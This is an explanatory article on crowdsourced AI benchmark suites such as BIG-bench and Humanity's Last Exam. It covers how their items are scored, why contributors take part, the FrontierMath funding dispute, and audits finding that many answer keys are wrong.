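# Crowdsourced evaluation suites and what they can tell developers about future models

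## What a crowdsourced evaluation suite is

A crowdsourced evaluation suite is a collection of tasks for testing artificial intelligence models, contributed mostly by many people outside the organising team. The organisers usually put out an open call, check the submissions, run the accepted tasks on a range of models and report the results together. The two best-known examples are BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that researchers at Google, OpenAI and many other places assembled in the early 2020s, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions from 2025. Both test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, and can then answer questions, write code and do much else. Researchers call any suite or single test used to compare models a benchmark.

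People use these suites to compare existing models and to try to predict what larger models that haven't been built yet will be able to do. A suite can be good for one of these purposes and poor for the other, partly because of how tests work.

### How a test works

The smallest unit is the item: one question or task with its instructions and its scoring rule. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reproduces a complete one from BIG-bench:

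- Instruction: infer the date from context.
- Question: "Today is Christmas Eve of 1937. What is the date 10 days ago", with the answer wanted as month, day and year in figures.
- Options: (A) 14 December 2026; (B) the same day in 1950; (C) the same day in 2007; (D) the same day in 1937; (E) 14 July 1938; (F) 14 December 1988.
- Answer key: D.
- Scoring rule: one point for D, nothing for any other option.

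To run the item, a tester combines the instruction, the question and the options into a prompt, the text the model receives. The tester may put a few solved examples, called "shots", at the start. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing alone changed scores drastically, but *State of What Art?* (2024) reports that each task in BIG-bench's two popular subsets has only one instruction template.

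Somebody, or more often a script, then marks the answer. One way is to let the model write freely and check whether its text matches the key. This is simple but strict, and a model that writes "the fourteenth of December" may get no credit if the key writes the date differently. The other way requires no writing. A language model assigns a probability to any continuation of a text, so the tester can take the most probable option as the model's answer. *GLM-130B* (2022), which describes a Chinese-English language model, compares the probabilities of the options' full text. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking from which Kearns took his data, compares only the probabilities of the options' letters, so under that rule a model always gives an answer.

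The date task on that leaderboard has 250 items, so a model that gets 175 right scores 0.70. Blind guessing among six options would score about 0.17, so a tester who wants guessing to count as zero can rescale the model's score to (0.70 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or about 0.64. The suite's headline number is an average over tasks, and the tester can choose which kind of average to use. A model that scores 0.9 on one task and 0.1 on another has an ordinary mean of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18, because any very low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply.

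A model can also answer the Christmas Eve item correctly without any subtraction, because only one of the six options falls in 1937 and matching the year is enough. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, found a similar shortcut in a BIG-bench task about naming shapes from drawing commands, where the answer was "triangle" whenever the code contained three line commands. A score is a count of right answers, and a reader who infers an ability from it can be wrong.

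### Which collections count

Under the definition above, a suite counts as crowdsourced because of where its items come from. BIG-bench clearly qualifies, since anyone could submit a task and hundreds of people did. A more recent example is *SkillsBench* (2026), which tests whether reusable written guidance helps AI agents with professional work. For that suite, 142 contributors submitted 400 candidate tasks, and 87 passed review. Humanity's Last Exam also qualifies. Its organisers offered prizes for questions, which changes why people contribute, but the contributors still wrote the questions.

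OpenAI Evals is harder to classify. OpenAI released it in March 2023, alongside its GPT-4 model, as software for writing and running tests. The company also opened a registry to which outsiders could add their own tests. In *GPT-4*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI said it hoped Evals would become "a vehicle to share and crowdsource benchmarks". Contributors release their data under a permissive licence, and OpenAI reserves the right to use that data to improve its service. The contributed tests are crowdsourced, but they only become a suite when somebody fixes a selection, runs it on several models and reports the results side by side.

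Inspect Evals is a very useful crowdsourced library of tests, but it isn't a crowdsourced suite. Volunteers mostly contribute code that runs existing benchmarks, such as SWE-Bench (real software faults to repair) and Cybench (a cybersecurity test), whose items other people had already written or collected. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created Inspect Evals with two partner organisations, and Allaire, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, called it a repository of community-contributed evaluations. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, counted more than 70 evaluations in mid-2025, and the number has since passed 120.

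Inspect Evals has also moved further from being a suite. Since 8 May 2026, new evaluations have stayed in their authors' repositories, and Inspect Evals only lists them. The maintainers explain in *About the Register* that users want reliable tests and only thorough checks can guarantee reliability, but checking every submission thoroughly creates too much friction for contributors. Anyone who runs an open call faces some version of this problem.

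Suites built from tasks that organisers buy from professionals are a borderline case. The nearest well-known example is the Remote Labor Index. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes it as taking real projects from freelancing platforms and having people grade the AI's work against the human original. Many outsiders produced the material, as in other crowdsourced suites, but the organisers decide which kinds of work to buy, so nobody can submit a test of something the organisers hadn't thought of. It seems reasonable to count such suites as crowdsourced while expecting fewer surprises from them.

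The number of contributors also matters. *ASI-Bench* (2026) has 60 research projects from 21 named contributors, 12 of whom share one affiliation, so the group is closer to a large author team than to a crowd.

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes on their answers, is not a crowdsourced evaluation suite. Its crowd scores the answers, and it has no fixed set of items with a scoring rule that a developer could rerun on next year's model.

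### BIG-bench and its subsets

BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, is named after the game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a test of machine intelligence. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (Akkus, Djakovic and Marquardt, 2023) summarises the BIG-bench organisers' complaints about the benchmarks of the time. Researchers soon had to replace benchmarks with harder ones, because models quickly matched human scores. SuperGLUE, a respected suite of language tasks, lasted less than 18 months before a model beat the human score. Benchmarks also tested a narrow range of abilities, often ones that models already had, so they were unlikely to reveal unexpected ones. And much of the data came from hired labellers who were not experts and had not written the tasks themselves.

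An open call could help with each of these problems. New tasks could keep arriving, which is why the organisers spoke of a "living benchmark". People from many fields would think of tasks that a single laboratory would not, and they could write them in languages other than English. Experts could write the items themselves because small tasks were welcome. Tasks could be small because BIG-bench mainly tests models without training them on the task first, so a contributor needs only enough items for a test. Reviewers judged submissions against ten criteria, including whether the contributor had justified why the ability was worth measuring.

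BIG-bench collected 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. Each task is a set of items of one kind, such as the date questions above. Subjects include physics, biology, software development, linguistics, social bias and child development. Human raters also did the tasks to provide a baseline. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by one of the 450 authors, reports that the models of the time improved with size but still performed poorly compared with the human raters.

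The organisers also ran the tasks on models of very different sizes. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) collects the published results for 51 models from six families, ranging from about two million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to more than 500 billion. Unlike most benchmarks, which cover a few current systems, BIG-bench came with results across a range of model sizes, which are necessary for projecting a trend.

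Running all of BIG-bench takes a lot of compute, so most people know it through one of two subsets. BIG-bench Lite is an official selection of 24 tasks that can be run quickly and with little compute. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes those tasks as representative, though Ye and colleagues could not find a public account of how the organisers chose them.

Mirac Suzgun and colleagues made BIG-bench Hard in 2022 by removing tasks from BIG-bench. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the rules they used. They removed tasks that had more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 items or no human baseline, tasks that were not scored by multiple choice or exact match, and tasks on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. The remaining 23 tasks contain 6,511 items. Some papers count 27 tasks because two of the 23 come in three levels of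 difficulty.

Only the last of those rules selects for difficulty; the others select for convenience. Even the last rule selects tasks that the models of 2022 could not do, which are not necessarily the tasks that matter or that later models will find difficult. BIG-bench Hard nonetheless became the standard test of general reasoning for some years. By early 2025, according to Kazemi and colleagues, the leading models scored above 90 per cent on it and developers had stopped reporting it. Their replacement, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, swaps each of the 23 tasks for a harder one. A team made up mostly of Google researchers built it by adapting published datasets and writing new tasks, so unlike BIG-bench, the best-known crowdsourced suite, it is not crowdsourced.

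### Tracking and extrapolation

BIG-bench's stated purpose was to "probe large language models and extrapolate their future capabilities". Those are two aims, and it helps to keep them apart. Tracking means using a suite to measure and compare models that already exist. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this when it pools scores on BIG-bench Hard with scores on other tests to compare models. Extrapolation means predicting results for models beyond the range of those already tested, such as larger ones. (Between the two lies interpolation, the filling of gaps inside the tested range.)

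An invented example shows how much they can differ. A suite has 1,000 items, of which 600 require a single fact and 400 require a long calculation. Three models, each ten times the size of the one before, score 20, 35 and 50 per cent. With 1,000 items, the chance error on each score is only about 1.5 percentage points, so the suite ranks the models reliably and works as a tracking tool.

The scores of 20, 35 and 50 rose by 15 points each time, so a fourth model, ten times larger again, would score 65 if the trend continued. But suppose every point so far came from the factual items, which are worth 60 points in total. The fourth model would then score at most 60 if it still couldn't calculate, and might score 90 if it could. The first three scores fit both outcomes equally well.

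Splitting the score by type of item reveals the ceiling at 60, but it doesn't help predict performance on the calculations, where an analyst has three scores of zero and no trend to project. The calculations may well be what someone worried about the next model most wants to know about.

The forum post *General capability* argues that benchmark scores may be merely ordinal, meaning they show that one model is better than another but not by how much. In the example, the even steps of 15 points depend on which facts the contributors happened to ask for. With more obscure facts, the same three models might have scored 2, 8 and 30, which is the same order but a steep curve instead of a straight line. Tracking requires only the order, so it still works, but extrapolation also requires the shape of the curve. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a combined index of many benchmarks, is more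 hopeful and finds trends in that index very useful for detecting whether progress has sped up. Combining many tests probably reduces the effect of any one test's choice of questions, though Epoch AI also grants that an acceleration would be easier to interpret if the index translated directly into real-world impact.

Extrapolation can still work sometimes. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of a programming benchmark from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But in the same announcement, it reported that GPT-4 did better on a task from a public competition where models had been getting worse as they grew.

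## Who contributes tasks, and why

An open call has to offer people something for their time. Organisers have offered co-authorship of a paper, prize money and wages. Some people also write tasks because a problem interests them or because they worry about where AI is heading. These motives attract different people and affect the tasks they write.

### Authorship and prize money

Two American organisations ran Humanity's Last Exam: the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing services to AI developers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Half of the $500,000 prize pool went to the top 50 questions, at $5,000 each, and the rest went to the next 500, at $500 each. Anyone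 with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

Most contributors were unlikely to win money. About 13,000 questions reached human review, so the prize money averaged roughly $38 per question. At least 1,950 of the 2,500 questions in the public exam won no prize.

Authorship was the surer reward, since one accepted question was enough to earn it. CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* also promised contributors a higher place on the author list for every further acceptance. This rewarded volume, because each question counted the same however long it took to write. Anyone who wanted a high place did best with short, self-contained questions from a field they already knew. One contributor, on a personal page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports 14 accepted questions, many of them from computational game theory, and a total prize of $500,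 or about $36 a question. The contributor was also pleased to have gained an Erdős number of 3, meaning three steps of co-authorship from the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Universities value the authorship too. The Centre for Fundamentals of AI and Computational Theory at Queen Mary University of London celebrates two of its members in *Søren Riis and Marc Roth are joint winners of Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) and points readers to the version of the paper published in *Nature*. Many academics probably value a *Nature* paper more than $500.

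Both rewards required questions that current models failed. Before anyone could submit a question, software tested it on several leading models of late 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer advanced only if every model got it wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to produce the 13,000 questions that passed. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to adjust the question, for instance by changing the number of options. Contributors were therefore writing questions to defeat particular models, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low first scores partly result from this design.

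### Prizes for easy questions

Google DeepMind is now offering prizes for elementary questions. On 24 November 2026 it launched Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Models usually get such questions right, so the exam tests whether they always do. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly across repeated attempts.

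*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single attempt but passed 85.8 per cent of families on average.

DeepMind's team wrote the first version of Humanity's First Exam, so it isn't yet crowdsourced. The public can now submit everyday questions that today's models still get wrong, through a hackathon that runs until 15 December. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the $50,000 in prizes consists of Kaggle merchandise, not cash, and that winning entries may shape later versions of the exam. This offer seems more likely to attract hobbyists than professors, which suits the exam because its questions need no expertise.

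The DeepMind team's criteria for its own prompts suggest what it values. A prompt had to be simple and relatable and have what the team calls "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The team began by collecting model failures that people had shared widely on social media. It also required each new starting prompt to make at least one of five models fail at least once. Contributors who follow the same criteria will find embarrassing failures, some of which will matter to people who want to rely on a model for routine work. But embarrassing failures aren't always important, and a dull spreadsheet error would probably score poorly on shock value even if it mattered.

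### Wages

Some tasks take too much work for a prize draw to attract contributors. ExpertCrowd-SWE, released in November 2026, tests whether AI agents can make substantial changes to large software projects. Its tasks come from paid engineers in the network of Toptal, a company that places freelance professionals with clients, so it is a borderline case of a crowdsourced suite.

To contribute a task to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an engineer first submitted a draft that named the exact version of the software, described the wanted change and explained how to grade it. If a reviewer approved the draft, the engineer built the test environment, wrote a working solution and a grader, and ran a leading model on the task five times. Engineers could use AI tools to help set up the environment, but not to come up with the idea or the solution. The median request is only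 148 words long, but the median solution changes 471 lines of code.

Wages make that kind of work possible and let an organiser insist on a specification. An engineer who wants to be paid again also has a reason to fix a grader that a reviewer rejects. But fewer people take part. Thirty-nine engineers worked on ExpertCrowd-SWE, and after checking and selection, only 17 had tasks among the final 100. Those 17 averaged about six tasks each, so one engineer's habits can affect a noticeable part of the score.

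The contributors earned wages instead of prizes, but the organisers still included only tasks that were difficult for the models available at the time.

### Research interest and concern about AI

Many contributors would write questions from their own research whatever the reward, and Humanity's Last Exam was designed to draw on this willingness. Its organisers accepted questions based on unpublished work and hands-on laboratory experience. One sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks which syllables in a verse of the Psalms are closed, based on recent scholarship on how medieval readers pronounced Biblical Hebrew.

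Questions like these are hard to find on the internet, as the organisers wanted, but they are also hard for anyone except the author to check. Specialists tend to ask about what is interesting within their field, so a suite can contain a great deal of expert knowledge without covering experts' routine work.

Concern about AI risk leads people to want a different sort of item, a problem so far beyond present models that a correct answer would be a clear warning. CAIS appealed partly to this motive when it wrote that humanity "must maintain a good understanding of the capabilities of AI systems" and asked for questions that would impress their authors if an AI solved them. This standard is hard to meet because the author has to guess which achievements will matter, and even if a problem impresses its author, a model can solve it by a method that has no wider significance.

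People with this motive also care who will use their work. If an AI company uses a question to improve its next model, that could defeat the purpose for someone who wrote the question as a warning, though a prize winner may not mind.

### Who is missing

Humanity's Last Exam required questions in clear English, so even its question about Hebrew syllables is written in English. Contributors came from fifty countries, but a doctor or lawyer who works only in Vietnamese or Portuguese could not easily take part. BIG-bench accepted tasks in other languages. An English-only suite can't measure how much worse a model performs when its users write in another language.

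CAIS also strongly encouraged contributors to be at least PhD students or to have five or more years in a technical industry job, because models had answered undergraduates' questions too easily in early trials. Others still contributed. The author list is ordered by number of accepted questions, and four of its first five names belong to independent researchers. But the call gave nurses, electricians and office managers little reason to contribute, and much of what they know doesn't fit a short question with one indisputable answer.

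ExpertCrowd-SWE has narrower gaps. Engineers could apply in four areas: compilers and language tools, systems and networking, databases, and software infrastructure operations. None of these obviously fits engineers who build mobile apps or website front ends.

People with sensitive knowledge are missing for a different reason. Organisers reject questions that draw on it. CAIS banned questions related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, and it banned virology altogether. That is sensible for an exam whose questions and answers anyone can download, but it meant that the experts best placed to recognise a dangerous ability could not test for it there. Evaluators who want such tasks have to recruit contributors separately, for instance through bounties.

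Commercial secrets have a similar effect. Toptal forbade its engineers to use an employer's or client's code in any form, and 98 of its 100 tasks concern public open-source projects with nothing private added. Much professional programming is done on private company code. An agent's score on open-source projects may carry over to that work, but developers can't confirm that from the suite.

### What organisers and sponsors gain

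Organisers get expert labour cheaply. The prize pool of Humanity's Last Exam comes to $200 per public question, and less if private questions are included. For that, the organisers received a question, an answer and a detailed written solution, often from someone with a doctorate. They also gained attention. Scale AI runs the exam's leaderboard on its own website, and its call for questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024), also promotes the company's evaluation laboratory. Scale AI sells evaluations to AI developers, so it benefits when they treat its exam as a standard.

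Toptal also has a clear interest. Its staff wrote the ExpertCrowd-SWE paper, which mentions a network of more than 30,000 vetted experts. The best model scored 67.3 per cent, and a business that hires out human engineers has some reason to welcome a test on which AI falls short. That doesn't make the result wrong, and other people can inspect the 24 public tasks and their graders, but they have to take the remaining 76 on trust.

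Google DeepMind's position is more delicate because it develops models and also runs an exam that ranks them against competitors. Its researchers hold 432 prompts that rival companies can't see. Keeping the prompts private helps prevent models from training on them, but the exam is fair to rivals only if Google also withholds the prompts from its own model developers. The team used models from three companies to choose its starting prompts, which at least avoids building the exam around a single competitor's weaknesses.

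Staff of AI companies also contribute to other people's suites. The Humanity's Last Exam paper lists affiliations with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. An employee who writes a question knows its answer and could pass it on. This seems a minor problem for that exam, because most of its questions are public and available to every company, and one person's private questions would hardly change a score. The problem would be much more serious if a single company had the answers to most of a supposedly private test.

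### The FrontierMath dispute

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, original mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. A commenter who had looked at Epoch AI's job advertisements said the pay was $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a record FrontierMath score. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which the four earlier versions had not mentioned. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* then criticized Epoch AI. The mathematicians who contributed problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss problems by email or put them into common online writing tools. Many took this to mean that no AI company would see the problems. Epoch AI had not actively told them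 that OpenAI was paying, and the post argues that, before agreeing to contribute, they needed to know their work might help make models more capable.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the post that the organisation had made a mistake. He wrote that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was providing funds, and it had not named the laboratory. He said it should have made openness with contributors non-negotiable.

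Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. OpenAI would receive those 50 problems without their solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

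This statement also says that the contract had not stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. That seems to conflict with Besiroglu's reply, but both could be true if the contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI but not from disclosing that it had a corporate sponsor. In that case, Epoch AI could have told every mathematician that an AI company was the sponsor, which mattered more than the company's name, and its failure to do so can't be blamed on the contract.

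Epoch AI is the main source for OpenAI's position. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, that it supported the separate held-out set, and that its employees had publicly called FrontierMath "strongly held out". Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that the o3 score was legitimate, but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. Epoch AI needed the held-out set for that test, and bruce pointed out in *bruce's Shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the set did not exist yet.

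Several people urged Epoch AI to get written confirmation of OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath. One contributor to the benchmark doubted this would help much, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept the promise and companies sometimes train on data without noticing.

Other critics thought the promise did not address the main problem, because a company that holds the problems and solutions can use them to improve its models without training on them. It can run the test as often as it likes on small experimental models and keep whichever training methods raise the score. If Epoch AI had kept the solutions and marked only finished models, OpenAI would have learned how good each model was but would have had far less help improving the next one. In these critics' view, mathematicians who hoped to provide a warning had instead given one developer a better tool for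 improving its models.

Some commenters were less troubled. One asked what difference the problems could make to a company that already had plenty of hard problems to train on. Another agreed that Epoch AI had made a mistake but guessed that the public benefit of knowing what models can do outweighed any acceleration.

It is hard to say how much FrontierMath sped up OpenAI's work, and nobody in the exchange had evidence on it. The argument about consent is much stronger because it holds whether or not OpenAI misused anything. The held-out set can settle doubts about a score, but it doesn't help a mathematician who would have declined the job if they had known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI has promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, including those who work on a further set of even harder problems that OpenAI has commissioned.

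## How contributed questions are checked, and how many are flawed

Contributors make mistakes, and the hardest questions are also the hardest to check. An item is flawed if its question is ill-posed, its answer key is wrong or its grader rejects a correct answer. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, re-graded six physics benchmarks and found examples of each flaw.

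A question is well posed if it contains enough information to settle the answer. One rejected question asks how long an electron took to travel from its source to a detector, and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds. It doesn't give the distance or the speed, so nobody can work out the answer marked correct, which is 33.

A clear question can still have a wrong answer key. Humanity's Last Exam contains a question about the angles between four stars as two different observers see them. It asks for the ratio of two nonnegative quantities, yet the key is −√2. The question's author had the right formula but made an error in the final arithmetic, which should give 2 − √2.

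The automatic grader wrongly gave a model zero on a problem about a rope tied around three balls. The model gave the tension as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the answer key had √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grader compared how they were written.

Tasks for AI agents can have more kinds of flaws because they also need a working computer environment. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) give as examples a task whose instructions say only to "sort the records", although the test accepts just one unstated order, and a task that requires a program that isn't installed. They think experts are especially likely to leave such gaps because they take the missing context for granted.

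Most flaws lower scores, because a model that does everything right still gets no credit. A wrong answer key can also raise a score slightly if a model happens to make the same mistake as the question's author.

### How Humanity's Last Exam checked its questions

Humanity's Last Exam tested questions for difficulty before quality, so human reviewers saw only the roughly 13,000 questions, out of more than 70,000 attempts, that the leading models had failed to answer correctly. The difficulty test was a little looser for multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the right option.

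The reviewers had graduate degrees in the fields they reviewed and scored each question against a written rubric. Phan and colleagues describe two rounds of review. In the first, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers chose which questions to keep from those that had done well in the first. The public exam has 2,500 questions.

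The organisers estimated that a review would take three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to verify the author's full solution if that would take longer. Five minutes is enough to notice a vague question or a missing unit but rarely enough to check a doctoral-level calculation, so reviewers had to trust the author's answer to many questions.

Thorough checking would have been expensive but perhaps possible. One to three reviews of each of the 13,000 questions, at three to five minutes per review, add up to between 650 and 3,250 hours. If a thorough check took two hours per question, checking all 13,000 would have taken 26,000 hours. Checking only the final 2,500 would have taken 5,000 hours, which at $100 an hour would have cost as much as the exam's prizes.

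After releasing the exam, the organisers checked it further by running a bug bounty, in which the public could report errors, and recruiting students to solve a sample of the questions in full. Phan and colleagues also estimated that experts disagree with 15.4 per cent of the published answers overall, and with about 18 per cent in biology, chemistry and health. The rate was 25 per cent when a single dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement.

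An expert who disagrees with an answer key can be wrong. Phan and colleagues point out that some questions draw on laboratory experience that a reviewer may lack, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the best option listed. Both points are fair, but they also make the exam harder to defend, because an outsider has no good way to tell a subtle question from a flawed one.

The organisers have also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they intend to keep updating as people report problems. Keeping it separate from the fixed exam makes sense because developers can still use the fixed one to compare this year's scores with last year's.

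### Why the difficulty filter concentrates errors

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong, and the organisers' software counted both as a success for the contributor. This matters a lot when only a small share of questions get through.

If 5 per cent of the 70,000 submissions had wrong answer keys, that would be 3,500 questions. The 5 per cent is illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure. If the models were marked wrong on all 3,500, those questions would all be among the 13,000 that went to reviewers. Filtering out the questions that models answered correctly would then have raised the error rate from 5 to 27 per cent, with no additional mistakes by contributors.

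In general, if *e* is the share of submissions with wrong keys and *h* is the share of sound questions that defeat the models, the share of wrong keys after the filter is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *h*)

In the example, *e* is 0.05. Of the 66,500 sound questions, 9,500 got through, so *h* is about 0.14. Better models fail fewer sound questions, which lowers *h*, but they still fail nearly all of those with wrong keys. If *h* fell to 0.05, wrong keys would make up just over half of the questions that got through. Organisers who want a harder exam next time therefore need to check it more carefully than the last one.

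The example is too simple. Some of the 70,000 attempts were probably repeated tries at the same question. Models also sometimes make the same mistake as the author, and those questions would have dropped out. If a fifth of the wrong-key questions dropped out this way, the remaining 2,800 would make up 22 per cent of the 13,000. Human review also reduces the share of wrong keys. If reviewers were half as likely to accept a question with a wrong key as a sound one, the original 27 per cent would fall to about 16 per cent in the finished exam.

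Contributors' revisions, by contrast, could introduce flaws. A contributor whose question did not stump the models could reword it and try again, and each rewording risked making the question ambiguous.

The same arithmetic applies to any open call that accepts only questions that current models get wrong, including the hackathon for Humanity's First Exam.

### How many questions are flawed

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI tools for scientific research, audited the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. It combined human review with AI analysis and compared the answers with published research. About 29 per cent of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

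This is well above the 18 per cent that the organisers found in similar subjects, but close to the 25 per cent they found when one person's objection was enough to count an answer as wrong. Much of the gap may therefore come from how many objections were required. Published research is also an awkward standard for an exam whose contributors were invited to submit unpublished findings, and an answer can be misleading without being wrong.

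*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit that covers all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts separately judged each question's wording, answer and rationale, which is the question writer's own solution. Several AI models then tried each question eight times, so the auditors could see where the models kept disagreeing with the answer key. Reviewers inside the team made the final decision and passed a question only if they found nothing wrong with its wording or answer.

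Only 668 questions passed as published. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections and AI models generated others. The internal reviewers chose among these corrections or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The auditors left the other 689 as uncertain.

Much more than 27 per cent of the exam is sound, because many of the revised questions had a correct answer and a faulty rationale. A faulty rationale is a nuisance for anyone who wants to learn from the exam, but it can't affect a score because graders never look at it.

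The published scores give a rough estimate of how many revisions affected marking. Among questions without images, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on those whose wording or answer changed, but only 10 points overall. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26 per cent of the questions without images. Several other models' scores give almost exactly the same figure. This probably overstates the number of wrong answers, because some of the changes only fixed notation. In computer science, 95 per cent of the faults that the auditors recorded in question wording were notation faults.

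The number of uncertain questions, 689, partly reflects which fields the auditors were prepared to judge. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle most disputes. They cautiously put questions from other fields in the uncertain group, though a historian or a linguist might have settled many of them quickly.

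Some corrections are plainly right. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the answer key placed the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem. A chemistry question used incorrect molecular masses, so its equations had no solution.

Others are more debatable. One question concerns a technique for speeding up language models, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asks what share of the proposals the target will accept if the same model plays both roles. The author's answer was slightly less than 1, because the hardware runs the two roles through different calculations and rounding makes the results differ a little. The auditors changed the answer to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. But an engineer who has built such a system might prefer the original answer, and Humanity's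 Last Exam deliberately asked for hands-on knowledge. The question should have specified theory or practice. The auditors' change makes it a question about theory, which may not be what the author wanted to test.

### How much the flaws change scores

Zhai and colleagues ran the same models on the original and revised versions of the exam. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the whole exam and then for only the questions whose wording or answer changed.

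| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
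| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Scores on the whole exam rose by roughly 7 to 10 points, and by slightly more for DeepSeek. The only change in the order of the models is that two that had tied on the original exam are now just over half a point apart. The flawed questions therefore did little harm to tracking among these seven models, but they did distort the level of the scores, which matters to anyone who wants to know how far models still have to go. If a fifth of an exam's keys are wrong, a model that never makes a mistake will score about 80 per cent, and a developer may take the missing 20 points for a weakness in the model.

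Grok 4.1 answered 43 per cent of the changed questions correctly after revision (last column), but only about 24 per cent of the unchanged ones. The second figure follows from the table if the changed questions are 26 per cent of the exam. The gap is smaller for GPT-5.2, at 52 per cent against about 40. The revised questions seem to have been easier than the rest even before revision.

The difficulty filter would produce this pattern, because it removed easy questions with correct keys but could let through easy questions with wrong ones. The gap may also have other causes. The unchanged questions include many from the uncertain group, some of which probably still have wrong keys. The auditors also used AI models to find suspicious questions and propose corrections, so some of the new answers may lean towards what models tend to say. The scores don't show how much each of these contributes,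 but the filter seems likely to account for a good part of the gap.

Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, some of them on the team that develops the Qwen models, so they had a conflict of interest in revising the exam and then testing a Qwen model on it. There is little sign of favouritism in the results, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8 points, fewer than several of its competitors. A more general concern is that higher exam scores make every AI developer look better, but the team has released its corrections, so other experts can check each one.

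### Removing questions and repairing them

The physics re-grading of September 2026 produced a much larger jump. Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, started with the 202 text-only physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol, then one of OpenAI's leading models, up to five attempts at each. Physics PhD students examined the 98 questions it failed every time.

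The students blamed the model for only 8 of the 98 failures. In 4 cases the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in the other 86 the question or its answer key was faulty. When the team removed those 86 questions, leaving 116 of the original 202, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47 to 79 per cent, and the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 47 to 76 per cent.

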